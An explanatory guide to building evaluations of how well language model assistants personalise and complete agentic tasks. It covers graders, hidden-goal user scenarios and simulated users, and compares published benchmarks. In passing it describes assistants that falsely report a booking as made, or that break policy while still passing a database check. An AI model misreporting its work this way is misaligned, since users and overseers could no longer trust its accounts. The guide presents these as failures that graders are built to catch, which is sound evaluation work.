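# How to build evaluations that track gains in personalisation and agentic ability in language model assistants

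## What these evaluations measure and why they are difficult

A language model assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a program that takes requests in ordinary language and either answers them or acts on them. These assistants at first only wrote text, but they now also search the web, edit files, keep notes about their users and make bookings. Developers release new versions every few months, and before each release they want to know whether the new version is better than the old one. This is fairly simple to test with arithmetic or factual questions, because the right answer is the same for everybody. It is much harder to test how well an assistant serves a particular person, because a restaurant that suits one user may not suit another, and few people list all their requirements when they ask.

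An evaluation is a set of tasks for an assistant, with rules for grading what it does. Most evaluations run automatically and without real users, so developers can repeat them after every change to the assistant.

### The parts of an evaluation

Much of the vocabulary comes from software engineering. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, defines most of the terms. To illustrate them, suppose a user writes, "Book a table for three near my office on Friday evening." The assistant has notes from earlier conversations, one tool for searching restaurants and another for booking them. In one of those conversations, about recipes, the user mentioned a stomach condition that rules out spicy food.

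A task consists of the request, the notes, the tools and a statement of what counts as success. A trial is one attempt at the task by the assistant. The same model may behave differently each time, so evaluators usually run several trials. The transcript is the full record of a trial, including every message and tool call. The outcome is the state of the world when the trial ends, such as whether the restaurant's system holds a reservation for three on Friday. A transcript may end with the assistant confirming a reservation that does not exist, which is why Anthropic tells builders of a flight-booking test to check the database.

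A grader is anything that scores some part of the transcript or the outcome, and one task may have several. A few lines of code can check the reservation. Deciding whether the restaurant suits somebody who cannot eat spicy food takes judgement, so evaluators often use an LLM judge, a second language model that reads the transcript and grades it. People can also grade, at greater cost, and evaluators can use their verdicts to check the LLM judge. A suite is a collection of tasks with a common purpose, such as fifty bookings for users with different diets.

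The harness is the software around the model that lets it act as an agent: the prompts, tools, memory and control code. Anthropic calls this the agent harness to distinguish it from the evaluation harness, which runs the tasks and adds up the grades. A score always depends on the agent harness and the graders as well as the model. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research results. A researcher then found faults in the tasks and the grading, including a rule that rejected 96.12 because the answer key gave 96.124991. The same model scored 95% after the faults were fixed and it was given a less restrictive harness.

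### Three abilities that can move apart

Personalisation means changing what the assistant does because of who the user is, in a way that serves that user. In the dinner example, it means passing over the Sichuan restaurant. Proactive help means asking, suggesting or acting on a need the user has not stated, such as checking whether the two guests have diets of their own before choosing a place. It also involves timing, since an agent has to decide whether its help is wanted at a particular moment as well as what it can do (*Deep Personalization*, 2026). Agentic ability means completing multi-step tasks with tools. For the dinner, the assistant has to find the restaurant, check the opening hours, fill in the form and make sure that the reservation exists.

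Suppose there are two versions of the assistant. The old one picks a mild Italian restaurant and asks about the guests, but leaves the booking form unfinished in three trials out of ten. The new one completes the form every time, but it asks nothing and picks the highest-rated restaurant, which serves Sichuan food, little of which the user can eat. A suite that counted only reservations would show a rise from 70% to 100%.

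The example is invented, but Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, measured much the same pattern. They started from two existing test sets, one of software faults and one of web research questions, and had a language model blur the precise instructions into vague ones. A simulated user, meaning a language model that plays the user, kept the precise version and could answer the assistant's questions. Each simulated user also had one of 20 preferences about the interaction, such as a wish for no questions at all. The researchers then scored three things separately:

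- productivity, or whether the work was right;
- proactivity, or whether the assistant got what it needed without putting the user to much effort;
- personalisation, or whether it kept to the user's preference.

Training an open model on task success alone raised its productivity on the software task (finding the functions that need changing) from 38.59 to 56.77. Its personalisation score fell from 69.07 to 57.43, and its proactivity score fell by about one point. On web research, productivity rose by 7.25 points and personalisation fell by 16.55. The average of all six scores barely changed, from 45.32 to 44.98, so a team that watched only the average would have concluded that training had no effect.

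The loss was avoidable. When Sun and colleagues rewarded all three qualities during training, all three rose on both tasks, and personalisation on the software task reached 89.26. In the first case, the training had not rewarded what got worse. However, personalisation in this study means respecting a preferred style of interaction, which is much narrower than knowing about a user's health or plans, and the score covers only sessions in which the assistant asked at least one question. Still, the result is a strong reason to report the abilities separately and to be suspicious of any single number for "a better assistant".

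### OpenAI's memory evaluation of June 2026

OpenAI's *Dreaming*, which appeared in June 2026 with a new memory system for ChatGPT, is an example of what readers usually get to see when a developer reports a rising score. ChatGPT's first memory system, from April 2024, saved notes only during a conversation, and mostly when the user gave a strong cue, such as asking it to remember a trip in July. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that reads across past chats and decides what to keep. The 2026 system builds on a more capable version of that process.

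OpenAI set three objectives for good memory and turned each into a test.

The first is to carry useful facts forward. In the company's example, an underwater photographer asks what to buy to get automatic flash control for "my underwater photography setup". Without memory, ChatGPT gives a general checklist and leaves the user to work out which parts fit together. With memory, it names the user's camera, housing and flash units and recommends a particular trigger. The test gives credit when the answer correctly uses such facts.

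The second is to follow preferences and constraints. If a user has said they are vegetarian and later asks for meal suggestions, the suggestions should be vegetarian. A looser example is planning a few free days in Singapore for somebody who likes wildlife photography and quiet dinners and needs strong air conditioning to sleep.

The third is to stay current over time. A user who was once in Singapore asks for takeaway that is still available tonight. ChatGPT lists all-night restaurants in Singapore, where it is 5:19 in the morning, if its memory is stale, and places near the user's home in California if its memory is up to date.

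The company ran all three tests on the systems of 2024, 2025 and 2026 and published the success rates as charts.

| Objective | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry facts forward | 41.5% | 67.9% | 82.8% |
| Follow preferences | 31.4% | 55.3% | 71.3% |
| Stay current over time | 9.4% | 52.2% | 75.1% |

Seven of these nine figures appear in The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*. *ChatGPT这个“做梦”功能，我希望所有AI都来抄* (2026), from the Chinese technology site ifanr (爱范儿), gives the same seven and the other two, 55.3% and 9.4%.

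These gains are large, and the design has merits. The three objectives are distinct, a failure on any of them would annoy a real user, and the evaluation rightly runs the same tests on three generations of a product. Staying current improved the most, as one would expect, since the notes from 2024 tended to go out of date. The 2026 system still failed on about one in six prompts for facts and roughly one in four for the other two objectives.

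It is harder to say what the scores mean for users, because OpenAI left out most of the details a reader would need to judge. It did not say whether the test users were real people with real histories, employees, or invented characters, how many users and prompts there were, or who or what did the grading. The comparison concerns the memory of paying subscribers, though Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* reported that free accounts would soon get the new system too. It is also unclear whether all three memory systems used the same language model. If the model changed as well, some of the gain may have little to do with memory.

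It is also unclear from the account whether the tests guided the model's development. The account describes the model as "rewarded" when it uses the relevant context correctly, which in machine learning can mean either a point on a test or a signal in training. The difference matters because a team that tunes a system against a set of prompts will normally see the score on those prompts rise, and some of the rise may be overfitting to the evaluation, which does not carry over to new users and tasks.

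The published examples also assess only the assistant's answer. Recommending the right trigger saves a photographer some work, but the tests don't check whether the flash fired, whether the traveller enjoyed Singapore, or whether users finished more of what they set out to do. In every example, personal information improves the reply. Anthropic warns against such one-sided tests based on its experience with web search, where a team that tests only whether an assistant searches when it should may end up with one that searches for almost everything.

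Anyone who builds such an evaluation faces the same questions. Whose needs does it represent? Did the developers see the test while they were improving the system? Do people get more of what they wanted when the score goes up?

### Why a fixed answer key rarely works

Anthropic advises that two experts in a field should independently reach the same verdict on whether an assistant has passed a task. Two restaurant critics could not do that for the table for three without knowing who is coming to dinner, because the right answer differs by user. Users also differ in whether they want personalisation. When ChatGPT's default model began to draw more on past chats, files and email in May 2026, Axios pointed out in *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* that not everyone wants a chatbot with persistent memory.

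The right answer is also partly unstated, and it can change. *VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark (a published evaluation that others can run) built around these two facts. It has 56 fictional users with more than 2,000 preferences between them, and its tasks cover food delivery, local shops and services, and travel. The assistant has to infer the preferences from past conversations and from logs of browsing, orders, reviews and searches, many of which are irrelevant or misleading. Between tasks, some preferences appear, lapse or shift.

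The best model tested, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded in about 50% of trials when it could see the user's whole history, and it succeeded in all four trials on only about a third of the tasks. When it had to rely on a memory system instead, its average fell to 45% or 43%, depending on the system. Claude models averaged 46.0 on the personalisation tasks, but only 27.4 on tasks that required the assistant to notice a gap in its information and ask or look before acting. Stronger models have come out since, so these scores will be out of date, and the kinds of error are more instructive. Chen and colleagues analysed transcripts from two DeepSeek models and found that the stronger one made fewer mistakes with tools, but preferences remained the main source of failure. Agents often chose whatever was popular or highly rated, much as the new version did in the dinner example.

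Memory is only part of the problem. Even when given each user's true preferences, DeepSeek models scored only 52.7 and Claude models 51.2. Knowing a preference is evidently a different skill from acting on it at the right moment. The experiments in *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) also support this distinction. Systems that retrieve stored records rarely supplied the applicable preference when the assistant had to decide, while a file-based memory selected preferences better but applied them where they did not belong.

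VitaBench 2.0 is limited because its users are constructed, the same language model (GPT-4.1) both played the user and graded the result, and user satisfaction is outside its scope. But it shows how to grade a personal task. Chen and colleagues wrote down what each user wants, kept that record from the assistant and gave the grader matching criteria. A hidden goal is a need or constraint that the grader knows but the assistant must infer or ask about.

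Hidden goals conflict with another piece of Anthropic's advice, that the task description should make clear everything the grader checks. A personal task breaks this rule on purpose, because the request for a table doesn't mention the stomach condition. The test is fair only if the assistant has some way to find out what it isn't told. Here, it can read about the condition in the notes and ask the user about the guests' diets. If the builder had put the condition in neither the notes nor the simulated user's instructions, booking the Sichuan restaurant would not be evidence against the assistant.

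## Writing user scenarios that say what success means

A grader can check a hidden goal only if someone has written it down. It belongs in the user scenario, a file that describes one user's history, current situation and request, and lists the goals and constraints the grader uses to judge success. The assistant sees only part of this file.

### The parts of a scenario

A full scenario has eight parts:

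- the history, which is whatever the assistant can look up about the user, such as past chats, a calendar or old orders;
- the situation, including the date, the tools and the state of the world (which hotels have rooms, for example);
- the opening request, in words that a real user might type;
- the hidden goals, which the request leaves out;
- the hard constraints, which any acceptable result must meet;
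- the soft preferences, which make one acceptable result better than another;
- the answers that the user will give if the assistant asks about something the history lacks;
- the failures, meaning anything that counts against the assistant even if it finishes the job.

A user would reject a result that violates a hard constraint, such as a dish containing nuts when they have a nut allergy, but would tolerate one that goes against a soft preference, such as a dislike of coriander. Scenario writers easily forget to prepare the user's answers to questions the assistant might reasonably ask. Without them, a simulated user has to make answers up, and the correct result may differ between two trials of the same task.

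### A worked example

Ruth is a fictional music teacher in Leeds. On Monday 15 February 2027 she writes, "Can you book my trip to Edinburgh for the weekend of 13 March? I need a train and a hotel." The assistant can read her calendar and past chats, and can search for and book trains and hotels.

Her calendar shows piano lessons until noon on Saturday 13 March. At 6 pm on Sunday she conducts a choir rehearsal back in Leeds. A few of her past chats matter, and they lie among a hundred or so that do not:

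- In February 2026 she bought a rail discount card that runs out on 20 February 2027.
- In May she was working part-time and asked for hotel rooms under £90 a night.
- In August she complained about a room above a bar and said she would rather stay further out than lie awake.
- In October she went back to full-time work and raised her limit to £140.
- In November she wanted the cheapest hostel in York, for a school trip.
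- In December she bought two tickets for a concert in Edinburgh at 7.30 pm on 13 March. She said she was taking her father, who cannot climb stairs.

The hidden goal is a weekend on which Ruth and her father both hear the concert and sleep well, and Ruth gets back for her rehearsal. The history doesn't include how her father will travel or whether they will share a room. If the assistant asks, Ruth replies that he already has a ticket from Newcastle and that they want separate rooms in the same hotel.

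| Criterion | Kind | How the assistant can find out | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ticket, for Ruth, on a train that leaves Leeds after 12.30 pm on Saturday and reaches Edinburgh by 6.30 pm | Hard | Calendar, December chat, asking | Code reads the booking record |
| A return train that reaches Leeds by 5.30 pm on Sunday | Hard | Calendar | Code reads the booking record |
| A fare without the discount card | Hard | February chat | Code reads the booking record |
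| Two rooms in one hotel on Saturday night, at least one of them step-free from the street | Hard | December chat, asking | Code compares the booking with the hotel's data |
| No more than £140 for either room | Hard | October chat | Code reads the booking record |
| A quiet hotel | Soft | August chat | LLM judge reads the hotel's description and reviews |

A trial passes only if it meets every hard criterion. The evaluator reports the soft score separately, so that a quiet hotel cannot make up for a missed rehearsal. The trial also fails if the assistant tells Ruth that the trip is booked when it isn't, or pays for a non-refundable room before finding out how many rooms she needs. The assistant loses a point if it asks her when she is free on Saturday, because the calendar already shows this.

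The situation needs to be designed as carefully as the criteria. Suppose the simulated booking system has twelve hotels with free rooms. Four meet the hard criteria, and one of those is on a quiet street. The highest-rated hotel in the city has a flight of steps at the door, so an assistant that chooses by rating fails. The criteria describe properties rather than name a hotel, so any hotel that meets them passes. The timetable has no trains between noon and 12.45, because it would be arguable whether Ruth could reach the station in time for a train at 12.20.

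### Where scenarios come from

Because Ruth is invented, her scenario exposes nobody's data and her author knows what she wants. But real people's histories may not look like hers. Builders have four main sources for scenarios, and each is weak where another is strong.

| Source | Realism | Privacy | Cost | True preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real chat logs | High, but only for what people tell a chatbot | Strangers' own words, which need cleaning | Cheap to collect, expensive to label | Unknown; annotators infer it |
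| Daily logs from recruited users | High, and wider than chat | Very sensitive | High; many participants drop out | Known from the users' own answers |
| People who supply their histories and grade the results | High | Sensitive, but participants can delete items first | High for each scenario | Known for each request |
| Generated lives | Depends on the generator | Little risk | Low for each scenario | Known, but belongs to no real person |

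#### Real chat logs

Xiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) built *AlpsBench* from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations with about 90,000 users. They picked long conversations, of 6 to 249 turns, and had a DeepSeek model extract facts and preferences about each user. They kept users who had implied at least one fact or preference without stating it, which left 2,500 cases. GPT-5.2 wrote the test requests and draft answers, and two annotators checked them independently.

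Real logs contain things that few people would think of when inventing users. Some users role-play with chatbots, and an assistant that helps a middle-aged professional with a CV should ignore the student he once played in a story. GPT-4.1-mini passed 26% of such tests, and each of the seven memory systems that Xiao and colleagues added to it lowered the score. Real users also reveal a lot indirectly. GPT-4.1-mini recovered 55% of the facts that users had stated but only 0.3% of those they had implied, while DeepSeek-v3.2 recovered 54% and 47%.

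DeepSeek-v3.2 came top on extraction, narrowly ahead of GPT-5.2, but that comparison needs some caution because the model also wrote the first draft of the answer key and judged the results. More importantly, nobody asked the WildChat users what they wanted, so the key records how careful readers interpreted their conversations, which may differ from what the users would have said.

#### Daily logs

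*Benchmarking Personal Intelligence Agents on Long-Horizon Real-User Daily Traces* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses answers from the users themselves. The researchers recruited 70 people to log their meals, work, exercise, shopping and moods in a mobile app, and asked each of them 100 multiple-choice questions about their preferences. The resulting benchmark, JARVIS-Bench, covers 42 of the participants, with 28 to 44 days of logs each. It excludes the other 28 because 14 logged too little, 6 didn't finish the survey and 8 didn't confirm that the generated parts of their record were faithful.

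Real logs are sparse, so about half of the roughly 440 events per person are synthetic, and the researchers planted clues to the survey answers in some of these. A model then has to answer the survey as the user did, choosing among four options. Across 54 models, accuracy averaged 34.8% with no information about the user and 47.2% with the full log. A written profile of the user added only another 3.5 points. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, reached 73.2% when it also had a deliberately vague summary of the user's survey answers.

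Zhang and colleagues conclude that behaviour gives a model more information than a self-description does. The planted clues weaken that conclusion somewhat. When the researchers removed these synthetic events for four models, accuracy with the full log fell by 2 to 11 points, and 11 points is most of the average gain from having a log. Three quarters of the participants live in the United States, so the typical answers may be typical only there.

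#### People who grade their own results

*BESPOKE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) examined what people needed from a particular answer, whereas a survey records what they prefer in general. Over three weeks, 30 people contributed 2,870 sessions of using search and chatbots through accounts the researchers provided. They then wrote 150 short questions and, for each, a full description of what they hoped to learn. The assistant never saw these descriptions. The participants scored sample answers from 1 to 5 on how well they met the need, depth, tone and style of explanation, and gave reasons for their scores.

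Two participants, an AI researcher and a media producer, both asked how social media has affected people's lives. The researcher wanted to hear about recommendation algorithms and generated content, while the producer wanted to hear about changes in family life and new professions. No answer that ignored their profiles could have served both equally well.

Kim and colleagues tested six search assistants, and all six did better when given the user's history. Average scores ranged from 48 to 56 out of 100 without it, and from 57 to 62 with a short profile made from the sessions relevant to the question. Pasting in the same sessions as raw text brought much smaller gains. Even with the best profile, answers contained only 19% to 31% of the specific facts users wanted.

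Assistants may have had no way to learn some of those facts. One participant who asked what digital literacy is also wanted its synonyms and antonyms and an account of how the idea had changed, and took a point off an answer that left out the synonyms. The published samples of that person's history are about web novels. Unless the rest of the history shows an interest in synonyms, no assistant could have known to include them, and it could not ask because the test allowed only one answer. Protecting privacy also limits what an assistant can learn. Participants were right to delete sensitive items before the researchers saw anything, but an assistant often needs to know about health, money and family.

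#### Generated lives

A language model can write thousands of user profiles. *PersonaLens* (Zhao, Vania and colleagues, 2025) took the ages, genders and backgrounds of 1,500 real survey participants from 75 countries and had a model invent everything else, including their tastes in music, food and travel and summaries of their past requests. Combining these profiles with 111 tasks in 20 domains gave more than 122,000 scenarios. The researchers tested models from 2024 and earlier on a sample of 50 users. Claude 3 Sonnet completed 96% of the single-domain tasks but scored only 2.13 out of 4 for personalisation. The other models were also better at completing tasks than at tailoring them to the user.

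Duan, Huang and Wei (2026), in *LifeSim*, tried to make the users' lives more coherent. They started from records of real people's movements around cities and had a model work out what the user would believe, want and decide to do at each stop, given the time, place and weather. Their benchmark, LifeSim-Eval, follows 120 users through ten events each, for a total of 1,200 scenarios in eight areas of life. Each scenario separates the user's stated intentions from the implicit ones. GPT-5 scored 76.9 on completing stated intentions and 48.9 on implicit ones, and most other models also had a gap of more than 20 points. Judging by the transcripts, one reason may be that assistants rarely asked a clarifying question when the goal was vague.

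*PERMA* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) covers only 10 users, but in depth, with 808 events and 2,166 preference details. The users' messages are deliberately messy. Users leave out what they are talking about, switch topic or language halfway through, and contradict themselves, and some messages copy the style of real ones from WildChat. Memory systems that linked related conversations found preferences more precisely than plain search over old dialogues did. These systems still had trouble when much time had passed or when a task drew on several areas of life.

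The builders of all three checked whether their simulated users were plausible, and Duan and colleagues also compared the timing of events with real check-in data. These checks can show that a user's life is coherent, but not that a real person living it would want what the user's file lists.

A sensible plan for most teams is to write or generate most of the scenarios, because this is cheap and makes the goals certain, and to take the awkward details from real logs. They can then collect a smaller set from people who grade their own results, to check whether the invented users want the same sorts of things as real ones.

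### Why a profile does not settle a preference

A writer in a hurry may describe Ruth as a sociable 38-year-old music teacher and let a model fill in her preferences. That description doesn't indicate that she would give up a central hotel for a night's sleep.

*VIBE-Bench* (Jiang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested this step from profile to preference. It used 3,504 generated personas, with conversations about work and hobbies that reveal each one's personality. The user then describes something upsetting, and the assistant has to respond with a way of coping that suits that personality, according to published correlations between traits and coping strategies. Six models chose a suitable strategy 21.48% of the time without any history, 18.36% with the full history and 24.22% with a summary of it. Models that the researchers had trained on the task did no better, but they got every case right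 when the history directly stated the preferred strategy.

Language models can evidently use a preference once they have it, but they fail to infer one from a user's personality. It is less clear that they should infer preferences this way. The correlations between personality traits and preferences hold across populations, but Jiang and colleagues warn that people with the same traits may want different things, that the correlations should never override what a user says, and that applying them to individuals can lead to stereotyping. A low score on VIBE-Bench is therefore weak evidence that an assistant serves individuals badly.

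Stereotypes cause a second problem when they shape the test users themselves. In PersonaLens, a model derived each user's preferences from demographic details, and the checks confirmed that the user's music, for example, plausibly fitted their age and culture. Another model that sees the same details can guess the music without reading the user's history. Even with real people, models given no information scored 34.8% on JARVIS-Bench, where chance is 25%, presumably because some answers are more popular than others. Invented users who fit a stereotype should be even easier to guess.

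Chen and colleagues varied the region, occupation and family of the users in VitaBench 2.0 so that demographic rules of thumb would not be enough. Liu and colleagues set some tasks before the user has revealed anything relevant, to measure how well an assistant does by guessing. Another method, which takes little work, is to write twins, users who share the same circumstances but have different preferences. Ruth's twin is also a 38-year-old music teacher in Leeds, with the same concert and the same father, but she likes to step out of the hotel into a busy street. An assistant that guesses will book both women the same hotel instead of using their histories to choose different ones.

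In *LUNAR*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote their criteria so that a generic answer earns little credit. They used synthetic app records, modelled on real ones, for 150 users. For each of 300 requests, they had a model answer without any user data, then looked for what personal information could add, and wrote the criteria around records that supplied it. The drawback is that personal information helps in every scenario built this way, as it does in OpenAI's published examples.

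### Preferences that change and facts that expire

Ruth said that her hotel limit had changed, but her discount card expires on a set date without anyone mentioning it. The card is valid when she writes but will have expired by the day she travels, so an assistant that checks it only against today's date will buy the wrong ticket. The hostel in York was for her pupils, though it could be mistaken for a new preference for cheap rooms.

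Every fact in the scenario needs a start date, an end date if it has one, and a note of whom it concerns. The situation also has to fix today's date, and the assistant has to be given that date. Otherwise the scenarios in a suite written in 2026 will gradually become invalid as the cards in them expire and the March weekends they mention pass.

Xiao and colleagues tested updating directly by giving a model a user's existing record and a new conversation, then having it decide what to keep, add or modify. GPT-5.2 did best, with an F1 score of 0.78. F1 combines the share of a model's entries that were right with the share of the right entries that it found. Three other models scored within 0.03 of GPT-5.2, so the task does little to separate the leading systems, though they all still make many mistakes.

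In PERMA, users' preferences change over time. Some events introduce a preference, and later ones refine, modify or deepen it. Users also reverse themselves within a single conversation, as when one asks for the biggest conference of the week and then finds the big ones too crowded. PERMA repeats tasks at three points in a user's life: before the relevant events, straight after them, and again after many unrelated conversations. A drop in performance between the last two points shows how much the assistant has lost over those conversations. *Know Me, Respond to Me* has a similar purpose, with more than 180 simulated histories of up to 60 sessions.

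The same method works for a single scenario. The right limit is £90 if Ruth asks for a hotel in June 2026 and £140 if she asks in February 2027. An assistant that always uses the first figure it finds, or always the larger one, will get one of the two requests wrong.

### Checks before use

Two people who grade the same transcripts against a scenario should reach the same verdict. The evaluation team can test this by giving both people the scenario and a handful of transcripts, some good and some bad, to grade separately. In Ruth's case, they will probably agree about the trains and disagree about "quiet". The team can fix this by rewriting the criterion, for example as "no bar or club in the building, and no more than one recent review that complains of noise at night".

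Jiang and colleagues did something similar for the 128 test cases of VIBE-Bench. Three annotators worked out from the conversations what each user was like, and their agreement on a shared sample, corrected for chance, was 0.84, where 1 is perfect. A fourth person settled the disagreements, and the team then revised six ambiguous passages. *PersonaFeedback* (2025) sorts its 8,298 cases into three levels of difficulty, and at the hardest level even human evaluators may struggle to tell which answer suits the user better. If people cannot agree on such cases, a model's score on them is partly noise, even though they make the benchmark look demanding. Even when graders agree, they may share a mistaken idea of what the user wants.

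A reference solution should pass the graders. To produce one, somebody who knows the whole file books the trip as a perfect assistant would. If it fails, the fault lies in the scenario or the graders. Perhaps no hotel has two rooms free, or the code reads 5.30 pm as 5.30 am. Kim and colleagues applied a strict version of this check and refined a model answer to each question until the person who had asked it gave it full marks. The graders should also reject failures, and testing this for Ruth means making five more bookings, each of which breaks exactly one hard criterion.

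Finally, the request must not reveal the hidden goal. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), who built a test of personalised product search, point out that existing benchmarks often use requests that the user has already refined, whereas real ones start out vague. If Ruth had written, "I need a train for me and two step-free rooms for Dad and me", the scenario would test little besides booking. Evaluators can check for leaks by running the request alone, without the chats or the calendar and with a user who answers no questions. The assistant should then almost never book two step-free rooms. It will sometimes pick the quiet hotel by chance, because one in four of the acceptable hotels is quiet, so a single scenario can't show whether an assistant remembered the bar.

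## Using simulated users and checking them against people

Given Ruth's request, one assistant may ask whether her father needs a ticket, another may propose a hotel and wait for her approval, and a third may book everything at once. A fixed script of her messages would suit at most one of them, so tests with several turns need a user who replies to what the assistant wrote. People can do this, but they are slow and expensive. Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) spent about $10,000 to collect 909 conversations between people and assistants for *SimulatorArena*, averaging more than 20 minutes each. Few developers can afford that for every new version, so most of these tests use a simulated user, and the score then depends partly on how well the simulator plays the user.

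### One trial of τ-bench

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, set a pattern that many later evaluations follow. The assistant handles customer service for an online shop (115 tasks) or an airline (50 tasks). It has a written policy to follow and tools that read and change a database. In one of the shop tasks, the customer is called Mei Davis, and a trial goes like this:

1. The simulated user receives a private instruction. Mei wants to return a water bottle, and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these, she wants whichever saves more money, but she also wants to hear both amounts. She is in debt, sad and very brief.
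2. The simulated user writes to the assistant, which sees the message, the policy and its tools but not the instruction.
3. The assistant finds out who she is and looks up her order. The simulated user sees the assistant's messages but not its tool calls.
4. The policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so Mei has to choose. The assistant should tell her that she can save $54.04 one way and $41.64 the other.
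5. The assistant calls the return tool with the order number, the bottle and her credit card.
6. The simulated user sends a stop signal once it considers the request settled.
7. Code compares the final database with the one correct final state and searches the assistant's messages for the two amounts. The trial scores 1 if both checks pass and 0 otherwise.

The conversation can take any course as long as it ends in the right state. There has to be a single right state, so the instruction settles Mei's choices in advance, much as Ruth's prepared answers do. Yao and colleagues ran each shop task more than 40 times and looked for mistakes in the ones the assistant rarely or never completed. Even so, 4 of the 40 failed trials they examined by hand were due to typos or ambiguities in the user's instruction. The check also misses some breaches of policy. An assistant that returned the bottle without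 asking Mei to confirm would break the rules and still score 1.

In 2024, a trial of a shop task cost $0.38 for the assistant and $0.23 for the simulated user. The simulated user also made mistakes, and once approved a lamp without checking that it had the required features. Yao and colleagues point out that real customers vary in skill and knowledge too, and that assistants have to cope with them. But a simulated user's mistakes could still differ from real customers' mistakes in kind or frequency, and the only way to find out is to replace it with people.

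### 451 people and 31 simulators on the same tasks

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 adults in the United States to play the customers in all 165 tasks, with three people on each task. They also ran the tasks with 31 language models as simulators, four of which were specially trained to imitate users or human conversation. The assistant was always GPT-5.2. After each conversation, the person or the model answered a survey about whether the assistant had completed the task and how efficient, human-like and smooth it had been.

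The researchers compared the customers' behaviour on four dimensions:

- Communication style covers length, politeness and variety. Of the messages that people wrote, 29% had three words or fewer and 15.3% contained a polite phrase. For GPT-4o the figures were 1% and 49%.
- Information pattern covers how much users reveal and how early. UserLM-8B, one of the specially trained models, put 4.8 order numbers, email addresses and similar details into each message, against 2.6 for people.
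- Clarification covers questions, doubt and certainty. GPT-4o expressed uncertainty in 14.6% of its messages, twice as often as people did.
- Error reaction covers frustration, accusations and changes of approach. GPT-4o changed its approach in 19.1% of messages and people in 8.4%, while people were more likely to accuse the assistant of something.

In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When the assistant asked for a name and postcode, the human user typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", while GPT-4o, as the simulated user, answered in full sentences and added that it did not remember the order number. The simulated conversation took three turns and the real one took eight.

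The User-Sim Index combines these comparisons into a score from 0 to 100. For each measure of behaviour, the researchers took the simulator's value M and the human value H and computed

2 × min(M, H) / (M + H) × 100,

which is 100 when the two are equal. For polite phrases, GPT-4o scores 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3) × 100, or about 48. The average over the measures in a dimension is the score for that dimension.

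Two more components cover results and ratings. For results, the researchers sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty and measured the gap at each level between the assistant's success rate with the simulator and its success rate with people. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of tasks at each level, and the component is 100 minus this error in percentage points. For ratings, they subtracted from 100 the average difference between the simulator's survey answers and people's. The index is the unweighted average of all six components.

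| Who played the customer | Style | Information | Clarification | Error reaction | Ratings | Results | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, compared with each other | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 97.4 | 91.9 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 74.3 | 88.1 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 77.4 | 73.3 | 88.1 | 72.1 | 82.8 | 73.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.4 | 71.2 | 50.8 | 48.9 | 72.7 | 91.9 | 60.3 |

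DeepSeek-V3.1 scored highest of the 31, but well below the 92.7 for people. Stronger models were not reliably better at playing users, and Claude Opus 4 (59.2) scored below the much older Claude 3 Haiku (61.8). The single index is a poor guide to choosing a simulator because its components measure quite different things. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sounded little like a customer, yet it matched people's success rates at each level of difficulty as closely as one group of people matched another. A team that only needs success rates might reasonably prefer it to DeepSeek-V3.1.

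Most of the general-purpose simulators inflated the assistant's success rate, which was 63.6% with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode", because a customer who volunteers details and tolerates errors is easier to serve. The assistant did worse with the four specially trained models than with people, which the researchers attribute to the models' trouble following complex instructions.

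GPT-5.1 also inflated some ratings. It rated the assistant's human-likeness higher than people did by 55% of the scale and its overall performance by 18%, but it was slightly stricter than people about whether the task was done. The people in the conversations also disagreed with the database check. They judged 70.6% of the trials that scored 0 to be successful, and a third of those that scored 1 to be failures or only partial successes. Customers cannot see the database, and this version of τ-bench contains known errors, so neither people's judgements nor the database check can be assumed correct.

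Telling the simulator to behave more like a person can make some of its behaviour more realistic and some less. The researchers prompted GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and get frustrated. Polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% seen in people. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human 6%, and the index dropped from 70.9 to 64.6. This was a single prompt on a small set of tasks, so a better one may exist, but a team that changes the prompt has to measure all the components again.

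The participants were mostly English speakers paid to play a role, and the behavioural measures rely on lists of words and patterns. The rate of error reactions, for instance, counts all messages, whether or not the assistant had just made a mistake. But when the researchers repeated the test on five simulators with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the assistant, the order of the simulators stayed much the same.

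### How the choice of simulator changes the score

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the assistant on the 115 shop tasks and changed only the model that played the customer. The assistant succeeded in 67.0% of trials with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The first three are hard to tell apart because results varied by a few points between runs, but the gap of nearly 9 points between the two Sonnet models is probably real. A developer who switched to a newer simulator between two releases could report a gain of that size without improving the assistant.

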